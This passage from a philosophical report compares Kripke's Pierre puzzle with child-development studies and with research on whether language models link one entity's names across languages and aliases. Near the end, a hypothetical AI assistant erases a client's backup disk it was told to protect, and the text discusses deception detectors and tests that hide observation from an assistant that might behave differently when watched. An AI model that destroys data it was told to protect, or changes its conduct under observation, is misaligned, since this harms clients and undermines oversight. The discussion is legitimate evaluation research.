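| 3 | 27% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | 63% | 67% |
| 6 | 90% | 87% | 93% |

Children passed the new tests about a year later than the false belief test. This delay might reflect an ambiguity in the question "Does she know that there is a pen in the box?", since yes is a defensible answer on its de re reading. But Gut and colleagues also asked 75 children to pick the sticker that the absent experimenter would put on the box, a task without this ambiguity. Among five-year-olds, 80% chose correctly in a false belief version but only 40% in the version with the car and pen. The gap had nearly closed by age six.

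This need not conflict with what Rakoczy and colleagues found. The experimenter who has seen only the car is like Heinz, because she thinks of the toy in one way and doesn't know its other use, but Susi thinks of the bunny and the carrot in two ways. A child who assumes that everyone thinks of a thing in all the ways the child does will be wrong about the experimenter but may still be right about Susi.

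Sprung, Perner and Mitchell (2007), in *Opacity and discourse referents*, found that few children made wrong predictions about someone who knew that a thing was a Lego block but not that it was red. Children seem to have more difficulty when the person doesn't know what kind of thing something is, although Rakoczy and colleagues found no such difference between the sock and the bunny.

Children also come to understand that people can intend something under one description and not another, as Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother. Proft, Schuenemann and Rakoczy (2019) place this understanding in the late preschool years, much earlier than researchers had thought.

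### Quick predictions

Babies and toddlers can't answer questions like these, so researchers watch where they look or how they try to help. These experiments suggest that children respond to other people's false beliefs well before the age of four. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for this. The fast one is present early in life and tracks where someone last saw an object. The slower one develops later, depends on language, and handles beliefs of every kind. If they are right, the fast system should fail when someone mistakes one object for two.

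Low and Watts tested this in 2013. According to Rakoczy and colleagues, they found that early, indirect responses such as looking fitted false beliefs about where an object was, but not about which object it was. Older children and adults who answered questions got both right. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy found the same contrast in *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind tasks* (2018). Their 84 three- to six-year-olds answered questions equally well whether or not they had to consider guises. In interactive versions of the tasks, 81 two-year-olds succeeded only when guises didn't matter.

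The evidence about very young children is unsettled. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, a study of 14-month-olds, cites findings that infants may keep track of some beliefs of this kind by 18 months, but leaves open whether they understand that partial information can lead someone to suppose there are two objects when there is only one, which is Pierre's mistake. Huemer and colleagues add that researchers have had trouble replicating results from these indirect methods in general. If the fast system has this limit, people may need to stop and think to predict what Pierre will do, even if they predict Max's behaviour immediately.

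### Adults make mistakes too

Yeung and Cheung tested whether guises take more effort than false beliefs in adults, who should understand both. Their participants in Hong Kong read, for example, that an object was both a fork and a spoon. They then read either that a man thought it was a fork or that he thought it was a knife. Next they saw a picture of him thinking of a spoon and had to say whether the picture was accurate. The correct answer was no in both cases, because participants were told that he had only one belief about what the object was.

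In the first experiment, 35 adults answered correctly 77% of the time when the man thought an object was a fork and 83% of the time when he thought it was a knife, and they took about equally long in both cases. The accuracy gap was wider in the third experiment, at 78% and 91%, but it disappeared for participants who read about properties instead, such as a tomato's being red and round. The second experiment, which had fewer participants, had not clearly shown this difference between kinds and properties. The third excluded many participants, including 48 who hadn't noticed that only some sentences were about what the man thought.

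These results suggest that adults find it slightly harder to remember that someone has only one of two correct ideas about an object than to remember that he has a wrong one. But the participants didn't have to work out what the man believed or predict what he would do. The man also resembles Heinz more than Pierre, since he thinks of the object in only one way. In real life, someone who recognised an object as a fork might well notice that it was also a spoon, so some participants may have found it hard to accept the instructions.

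### Do these results tell us about laws?

Such experiments bear on the dispute over (R), (F) and (C) if a law of folk psychology is a rule that people follow when they predict each other. By about six, children take into account whether Susi knows that the ball is the rattle, as they would if they followed (C). They could also be following (F), because the experiments vary whether she connects her two ways of thinking of the object, not which ways they are. A Russellian can say that the children use a rule like (R) and have learned when to expect exceptions.

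If a law is instead supposed to describe what really makes people act, we can't establish it by showing how people predict each other's actions. Many four-year-olds wrongly expect Heinz to look for an eraser in the die's box.

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, gives another reason not to move from the first kind of law to the second. Psychologists often cite Davidson for the assumption that ordinary people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour. Curry argues that they have no evidence for this assumption and prefers Gilbert Ryle's view that to say someone believes something is to say that they are disposed to act, think and feel as if it were so in a great many situations. Curry's example is a niece who freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong. Knowing that she believes her mother loves her unconditionally helps us see the confession as part of how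 she generally lives, and we needn't suppose anything about the workings of her mind.

Curry accepts that she wouldn't have confessed without this belief. Using the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction, he says that her confession *depends* on the belief, but that people needn't think of the belief as part of a mechanism that *produced* the confession. People may say that beliefs are inner causes if asked for a theory, but this doesn't show that they rely on that theory when they explain what others do.

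The experiments with Susi are compatible with this. A child who understands that Susi would have looked in box 2 if she had known about the rattle understands that what Susi does depends on what she knows. Perner and colleagues propose that the child has mental files, not that the child thinks Susi has them. So even if everyone predicted by guise, they might not think of guises as Schneider does, as symbols in the mind that are parts of a mechanism.

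But on Curry's view, we still have to take guises into account. Pierre acts as if London were pretty when the French agency phones, and as if it were ugly when he opens his front door. Each belief fits a pattern, and we can't say which situations belong to which pattern without mentioning how he is thinking of the city.

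## Do language models treat one thing as two under different names?

A *language model* is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Such programs produce the answers in chatbots like ChatGPT. Some of what a model can say about London comes from English text and some from French text, so it might answer differently about "London" and "Londres", as Pierre does. Researchers can check this by asking the same question under both names and comparing the answers. (Whether the answers express beliefs is a further question.)

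### The same question in two languages

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) compared how several early models ranked possible endings to the same sentences in 17 languages. Each sentence, such as "Steve Jobs worked for", had about ten possible endings. The consistency score gives most weight to the top-ranked endings and counts two languages as agreeing even if both answers are wrong. BLOOM-3b averaged only 25%, where 100% would mean identical rankings. Larger versions of BLOOM were more accurate but barely more consistent.

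Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a model connects the two names, because it may have learned the fact separately in each language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked about things that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. GPT-4o carried over to the other languages 67% of the answers it got right in the original language, and Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 65%.

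Goldman and colleagues then gave another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, increasing amounts of help:

| What the model received besides the question | Answers carried over |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% |
| A hint to use what it had learned in other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 70.0% |
| The original language and the article's title in it | 75.8% |
| The text itself, in the original language | 96.0% |

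The model had little trouble moving between languages when it was given the text, so the difficulty was mainly in retrieving what it had learned. However, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and all of them did better on average when the evidence they read was in English.

A shared script seems to matter more than a shared language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before answering. After allowing for question difficulty and how well each model read each language, they found that a correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely if the question was in the same script as the original information. Once they took script into account, it made no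 significant difference whether the languages were the same or related. Pierre's two languages, French and English, share a script, so they should be among the easier pairs.

The problem persists in better models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same questions in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate but still inconsistent. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), the inconsistency has moved to harder questions and rarer facts as models have improved.

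Models sometimes answer a question correctly in a local language but not in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) looked at questions about particular regions that a model answered correctly in only one of two languages, English or the local one. The correct answer was in the local language in 61% to 73% of these cases for the leading models, and in 36% to 61% for models whose parameters anyone can download.

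We can't treat every such difference as a sign of two guises, because a model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice in one language. *Knowledge Localization* reports that this happens much more in languages with little training text. Pierre's answers differ between French and English but are always the same within each language.

### When the sources disagree

Pierre got opposite impressions of London from French stories and from the streets around him. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly gave eight models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, together with the English article on the same subject, and asked about one fact in both languages. To make it likely that the answers came from the articles, they used only facts more recent than the model's training data that the model got wrong without the articles.

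At first, only the article in the other language contained the fact. The larger commercial models, such as GPT-5.5, answered about equally well in both languages, while three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse in English. Ki and colleagues then made the English article contradict the other one, for instance by changing a date. All eight models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original answer 55.7 percentage points less often when the question was in English.

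The same thing happened when the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact between the articles. GPT-5.5 then gave the English article's answer to 76.5% of the English questions but to 20.4% of the same questions in the other languages.

This closely resembles Pierre assenting in French to what he denies in English, but the explanation is probably different. The commercial models could use the foreign article when it was the only one with the answer, so they could evidently connect it with the English question. They are more like a librarian who answers French visitors from a French encyclopedia and English visitors from an English one, without mentioning that the two disagree.

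Further training nearly removed the difference in the three small models. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 63 points to between 1.5 and 2.3. But the training also rewarded the model for giving the original answer in English, so it may not have taught the model to detect conflicts between sources.

### Two copies of English

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two identical copies of English to find out how the separation between languages begins. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each copy had its own set of tokens, so nothing marked "dog" in one copy as the same word as "dog" in the other.

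The researchers added invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They measured how much reading a fact in one copy helped the model answer questions about it in the other. On their scale, 100% means it helped as much as reading the fact in the language of the question, and 0% means it didn't help at all. The score was about zero (−2.6%), and a model with seven billion parameters did no better. The score for English and Arabic was 0.9%.

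The model had built similar internal structures for the two copies without matching the words. This resembles Kripke's version of the story with England and Angleterre, where everything in one has a counterpart in the other but Pierre has no information showing that the counterparts are identical. When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the score rose to 82.7%.

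These were small models trained on only two languages. Goldman and colleagues' results suggest that large commercial models carry far more knowledge between languages, perhaps because their training also included translations and texts that use both names. But *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also found limited sharing between two natural languages, English and Persian. It continued a model's training without any Persian text about the test topics, and most of what the model had learned about them in English was not accessible in Persian.

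### One language, two ways of picking someone out

A model can have similar trouble within English. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test with invented celebrities. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

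This failure is odder than Pierre's. Pierre has never heard that London is Londres, but if someone told him, he would immediately see that Londres is London. The model was trained on a sentence connecting the name with the description, but could use the connection in only one direction.

Models seem to fail on reversed questions because of the order of the words in the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both orders largely removes the problem, and that the failures don't come from misunderstanding how a relation and its inverse are connected. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

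Newer models do much better with ordinary facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model might correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. Without time to reason, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order, and 74% when it was reversed. Reversed questions were no harder for the models when they could pick the answer from a list. Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from nine points to two.

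But a model that answers in both directions hasn't necessarily stored a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found little evidence that these methods produce one representation for both directions. The models seemed to store each direction as a separate entry.

### Aliases

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested cases closer to Cicero and Tully. They asked 13 models the same question about a person or thing under its main name and under another name. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, an actor.

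In a pilot study with 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia-12B got one question right and the other wrong in 23.7% of the pairs. Usually it answered correctly only under the main name, but in 608 pairs it answered correctly only under the alternative. In the main study, models handled small spelling changes well but had more trouble with aliases and abbreviations. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent. The only commercial model tested was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, so today's best models may well do better.

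These models partly connected a person's different names. A model was more likely to answer correctly about a person who appeared more often in the training text under *any* name, even after the researchers allowed for how often the name in the question appeared. Reading more about Cicero, by contrast, would not help Jones answer questions about Tully.

Researchers can also insert a new fact into a model and see which other answers change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) proposed editing a model's information about the singer Prince's siblings, then asking about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson", which it treats as an alias. If that answer doesn't change too, the edit has affected only one way of asking about him. Later work, including *UniEdit* (2025), still uses this test. *UniEdit* also tests whether a model can recognize that two descriptions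 refer to the same thing.

Qi and colleagues tried a similar test across languages. In a small sample, facts they inserted in English carried over only to languages whose rankings already agreed well with the English ones. This fits the idea that only some languages share a route to a fact. But editing methods are far from perfect, as Goldman and colleagues point out, so an edit may fail to spread because of the method rather than the model.

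### Working out which city it is

Models can sometimes discover an identity that they haven't been told. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by code numbers. One of the places was Paris. The known cities in the training data for Paris were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't identify it from a close neighbour. When later asked which city a code number stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average.

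None of the training examples contained the answer, so Treutlein and colleagues' model had to combine information from many of them with the geography it had already learned. Pierre could likewise use a map to work out that Londres is London if he learned how far Londres is from Madrid and Rome. Kripke argued that Pierre can't discover this by logic alone, and the model didn't use logic alone either.

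But the result shows that a model can connect a new name with an old one. Gaber and colleagues found that two copies of English share almost nothing, but the two cases differ. GPT-3.5 already had the name "Paris" and plenty of information about the city before it was trained on the code number, and both names appeared in the same language. The distances also connected the code number directly with cities it already had information about, while nothing directly connected the two copies of English.

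### What the languages share inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that Claude uses some of the same features for English, French and Chinese, so it doesn't have completely separate systems for French and English.

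Other studies find that models process different languages partly in shared ways and partly in separate ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models process equivalent questions in different languages in much the same way, even when no language dominates their training. Changing a few features in the final layers, the last stages of processing, was enough to change the language of the answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many features that belong to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested models on mixed-language statements that referred to the same things. The models' consistency depended on the languages and their scripts,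 and one layer acted as a bottleneck.

Shared features don't rule out a confusion like Pierre's. He can compare what he takes to be two cities because he knows that "jolie" and "pretty" mean much the same, yet he still has two ways of thinking of London. A model could similarly use one feature for beauty, or for cities in general, in both languages and still fail to recall in English what it learned about a particular town in French. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the model uses the same representation for that town in both languages and can retrieve the same facts through it.

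### How close is this to Pierre?

A few writers connect such questions with the philosophy of names. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) uses Frege's distinction between sense and reference to motivate tests across translations and paraphrases. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind* (2024) discusses Pierre and says his case is common and easy to describe if we count individual belief *tokens* instead of types of belief. Neither paper compares Pierre's case with the results above, as this report does below.

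If someone convinced Pierre that London is Londres, he would immediately combine his two sets of opinions. Nishida and colleagues tested whether Pythia-12B recognises when two names refer to the same thing by asking questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, so its answers hardly depended on whether the names matched. Such unreliable answers differ from Pierre's firm denial that London and Londres are the same city.

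Bandarkar and colleagues made three reasoning models begin their reasoning with a sentence giving the original name of whatever the question was about. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the question was in a different script from the original information, and by 0.5 points when the script was the same. If the models had been like Pierre, with the fact available under one name and missing only the information that both names refer to the same thing, we would expect a much larger improvement. Failing to connect the names seems to explain some of their errors, but not most.

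Pierre also can't resolve his conflict by reflection alone, but the models Calderon and colleagues tested often did better after reasoning. Models designed to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. In this respect they are more like the person who can't think of a word ending in "mt". Reasoning isn't always enough, though. Bandarkar and colleagues found the gap between scripts even in models that reason before answering, and reduced it a little by training two models to consider what the original name might have been.

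The same pattern of answers can come from at least three causes. In Gaber and colleagues' models, nothing connects the two names, which is the closest match to Pierre's case. In many of the failures that Calderon and colleagues describe, the model has stored the fact but doesn't retrieve it. Ki and colleagues' models are given both accounts and follow the one in the language of the question.

When the strongest models in these tests answer from memory, failed recall seems to be the most common of the three. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, judging by whether the models could reproduce them in their original context, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning. The study was not about translation, so it doesn't measure how often a model lacks the connection between a French name and an English one.

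Researchers looking for a model that is confused in the way Pierre is would do better to ask about an obscure town with two names than about London, since any current chatbot will translate "Londres" as "London". They would have to ask, in each language, whether the town is pretty and whether the two names refer to the same place. If the model gave opposite opinions of the town in the two languages and consistently answered that there were two towns, even after reasoning, it would be much more like Pierre than a model that merely gave different answers in French and English.

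## Can beliefs and goals be attributed to a system that treats one thing as two?

Suppose researchers found a language model that was as confused about a small town's French and English names as Pierre is about "Londres" and "London". The natural description, that the model has beliefs like Pierre's, assumes that both names refer to the town when the model uses them, and that a language model can have beliefs at all. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions.

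### Do the names refer to one thing?

A model can't mistake one town for two unless its words are about a town. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from *bibliotechnism*, the view that a model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does, and has no beliefs or desires. They argue that a model's words could refer even if this view were true. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copies would still refer to Shakespeare, because a causal chain connects it to a name that somebody wrote.

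A whole sentence needs more than this to be meaningful. A program that copied single words at random might happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the sentence would mean no more than one formed by wind in sand. Lederman and Mahowald think modern models differ from such a program because training on intelligible text makes their output intelligible.

A model's "London" and "Londres" can refer to the same city whether or not the model believes anything. But contradictions between what it says under the two names aren't enough to show that it has mistaken one city for two. A library's French and English guidebooks can contradict each other about London, and nobody would say that the library had made that mistake.

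Names that a model invents are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure of its choice under a new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him, so the model couldn't have copied the reference. The reference might come from the intentions of the people who built the model, rated its answers, wrote the prompt or read the result, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each suggestion. For example, if a word had meaning whenever a listener could learn something from it, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain would be speaking English.

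Intentions would explain how the model can introduce a name, just as they do for a person. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The example is the reverse of Pierre's case, because the model has given one man a second name on purpose.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's argument that a model's names refer through chains of communication like those Kripke described. The paper denies that a model's names belong to such chains, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning because of the intentions behind its design. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, our model's French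 and English answers don't contradict each other, because neither is a claim about the town.

### Is it only a convenient way of talking?

Many sceptics think we attribute beliefs to chatbots out of habit. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that language models have no beliefs, and that people are misled about this because they instinctively infer mental states in anything that can converse with them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words.

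Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to Shanahan that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we keep track of the truth partly because doing so helps us reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because doing so helps it predict words.

*Interpretationists* go further. They think a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation of this kind makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we can't tell that an apple wants this except by watching it fall. But if we tell a model that Lu is a professor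 of French history, and suppose that it believes this, we can predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours. It would be far harder to make these predictions from a description of the model's internal calculations.

Interpretationists can accept some inconsistency. But if a model gave wildly conflicting answers to every question about Lu, the hypothesis that it had beliefs about Lu would no longer explain its behaviour. We can still attribute beliefs to a model like Pierre, because Pierre's answers are easy to predict once we know that he has two guises for London. An interpretationist should therefore ask whether a simple hypothesis predicts the contradictions, and not just count them. If the hypothesis also predicts new answers, we haven't invented the guises just to explain away the contradictions.

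Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They chose 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked each model 16 questions about each case. In some they asked how likely something was, and in others they asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They used one kind of answer to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and from this number predicted the other kind.

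For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when Smolin and Wilder reworded the same choice. Allowing two numbers for each case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

None of these tests gave one thing two names, but researchers could adapt the method by using our town's French name in half the questions and its English name in the other half. If one number predicted all the answers, we would have no reason to attribute two guises to the model. If we needed a different number for each name, as we did with Pierre's 90% and 10%, an interpretationist would have good reason to attribute two.

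It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. So one run of a model might work out that there is only one town while another still treats it as two. We would then have to attribute the confusion to a particular run, not to the model in general.

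Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results, and so agree with the interpretationist about what the model will do, but still deny that models have beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to continue without settling this dispute. Even a thermostat clearly represents the temperature and has a goal in some sense, and we can define *generalised* attitudes that don't require a mind. The problem about guises remains, because we still have to say what the system represents and aims at.

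### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they look inside it. Researchers can train a *probe*, a separate program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. Suppose a probe indicates that our model marks "the town is pretty" as true under the French name and false under the English one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether such marks are like beliefs, and a system can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

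*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right about things we expect the model to know. Our model can easily meet this standard, because one mistake about an obscure town makes little difference. Herrmann and Levinstein would also test accuracy only on settled facts, which exclude whether a town is pretty.

*Coherence* requires the marks to be roughly consistent, to work for compound sentences as well as simple ones, and to stay the same when we rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark. Whether our model passes depends on whether swapping one name of the town for the other changes a sentence's meaning. On the Millian view it doesn't, so the model fails, but on the Fregean view it can, so the model may pass.

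Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief about the state of the world that a sentence expresses, which suggests the Millian answer that both sentences should get the same mark. But Pierre would then fail too, although he makes no logical error. We could avoid taking sides by requiring the same mark only when the model accepts that the two names refer to the same town. Pierre would pass this test because he doesn't accept that. A model that accepts it and still marks the sentences differently would fail.

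The problem may also lie in the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negative sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently detected something other than truth.

*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the marks to work for every topic. If we needed one probe for French sentences and another for English, the model would do badly by this standard, and it would be harder to say that its two marks were conflicting answers to the same question. Pierre believes things in the same way in both languages, so this difficulty doesn't arise for him.

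*Use* requires the marks to guide what the model writes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers changed its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should stop recommending one. With our model, they could change the mark on the French sentence and see whether its travel advice changed only under the French name. If it did, that would be better evidence of two beliefs than a difference between two answers.

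### How to list what a system thinks

Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logging* system, which would record another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record that the program's goal is to win, that it is 80% sure a certain queen move will win, and that its next goal is to make that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

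Chalmers takes the format for these logs from a 1974 paper in which Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. Each of Lewis's entries gives an attitude, its strength, a time and a sentence, which can be in Karl's language or in ours. Neither language works for every log, because a log of Pierre's beliefs in English would give two conflicting strengths for his belief that London is pretty, and a log of Peter's would contain conflicting entries about Paderewski even in his own words.

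A log therefore has to identify guises as well as sentences. Chalmers allows new notation for thoughts that neither our language nor the system's can express. He also suggests recording *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system, and says we can often do this with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". In Pierre's log, we could similarly use "the city I heard about in France" and "the city I live in".

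Researchers use *causal tracing* to find where a model stores a fact. They disrupt the model's internal activity, then restore parts of it until the right answer returns. Chalmers reports that "Cheese" and "Fromage" "get handled in quite separate ways". He treats this as a weakness in the method and concludes that it isn't finding a robust representation of the concept. He may be right about cheese, but the log of a system like Pierre *should* keep the two names apart so that readers can see the system's confusion.

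Chalmers also points out that a complete log could be infinite, and suggests recording only the judgements active at the time. But the most important fact about Pierre is that he has never judged that Londres is London, and a log of active judgements would leave this out. Chalmers's idea of also recording the reasons behind each attitude would help, because we could then see that a belief about "Londres" had played no part in a decision about "London".

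### The client's backup and volume 7

Failing to connect two names can do more harm when a system acts on them. Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to protect "the client's backup" and to clear "volume 7". These are the same disk, but nobody has told the assistant, and it erases the disk. Its log might look like this:

| Entry | As the assistant would put it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
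| Goal | Keep the client's backup intact | Disk A |
| Goal | Empty volume 7 | Disk A |
| Action | Erase volume 7 | Disk A |

The sentence "It aimed to destroy the backup" is true read de re, because the assistant aimed to erase a certain disk and that disk was the backup. It is false read de dicto, because the assistant had no goal that it would describe as destroying the client's backup, and it had the goal of protecting the backup.

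We need the de dicto reading to predict what the assistant will do next. It might learn, for example, that volume 9 holds a second copy of the client's backup. If its goal had been to destroy the backup, we would expect it to erase volume 9 too. Since its goal was only to empty volume 7, it should leave volume 9 alone. De re reports don't help with this prediction, because they attribute to the assistant both the goal of erasing the disk and the goal of keeping that same disk intact. But as with Pierre's weekend, someone who wants to know whose files are about to be erased also needs to know which disk "volume 7" is.

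The de dicto reading also matters for blame because it shows that the assistant didn't mean to harm the client, though this doesn't fully excuse the assistant. If it could have found out what was on volume 7 by reading a list of disks, it was careless not to look. If no such list existed, most of the blame belongs to whoever gave the two instructions. The de re reading identifies what the client lost, and so what the company may have to replace.

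We also need to know about the guises to judge what the assistant says afterwards. Suppose it reports that the client's backup is safe. This is false, but Smolin and Wilder point out that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone. A lie detector might register that the assistant represents volume 7 as empty, treat this as a belief that the backup is empty, and wrongly classify the report as a lie.

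To find out whether the assistant made a mistake or wanted the backup gone, we can restore the disk and run the assistant again after telling it that volume 7 is the client's backup. If the first run was a mistake, the assistant should now stop or ask what to do. We couldn't run this test on Oedipus, because we can't return him to the time before his wedding and tell him who Jocasta is.

However, an assistant that wanted to destroy the backup might stop because the message suggests that someone is watching. To avoid suggesting this, we could put the information in a list of disks that the assistant reads as part of its work. It might also stop after *any* unexpected message, so we should check that it carries on when we tell it something irrelevant, such as which shelf the disk is on.

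If the assistant carries on after learning that volume 7 is the backup, it may be putting the instruction to clear the disk ahead of the instruction to protect the backup. Or it may have failed to use the information, as models sometimes do. To test whether it instead wants to destroy the backup, we could move the backup to volume 3, tell the assistant, and leave its instructions unchanged. An assistant that is only following the instruction to clear volume 7 will still clear that volume, while one that wants the backup gone will try to erase volume 3.

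*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts the system's behaviour, but warns that beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals. A change of context can easily alter a model's beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Our message might lead the assistant to play a careful technician, so we should repeat the test with different wording and in different settings.

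### Do measures of goals depend on the description?

Researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. They consider how a mouse that wants cheese would behave at each level of skill and choose the level that best predicts the real mouse. For one choice between two actions, the score is

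average log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(½).

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the highest possible score here, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Suppose the assistant has two options, clearing the disk and leaving it alone. On this measure, it scores 0.69 both for the goal of emptying volume 7 and for the goal of destroying the client's data, because the same action always achieves both. The measure depends on what each action brings about, not on how the assistant thinks of it, so in this respect the measure is like a de re report.

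The assistant even scores 0.69 for the goal of *preserving* the data. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a system that does as badly as possible at a goal scores the same as one that does as well as possible, since neither result looks like an accident. They suggest we could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The assistant would then score −0.69 for protecting the backup, although that was one of its goals.

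We can separate the two descriptions by using situations in which they no longer pick out the same disk. Suppose the backup is on volume 7 in half the tests and on volume 3 in the other half, and a record that the assistant can read says which. It has to clear one of the two disks. By the same formula, two different assistants would score as follows:

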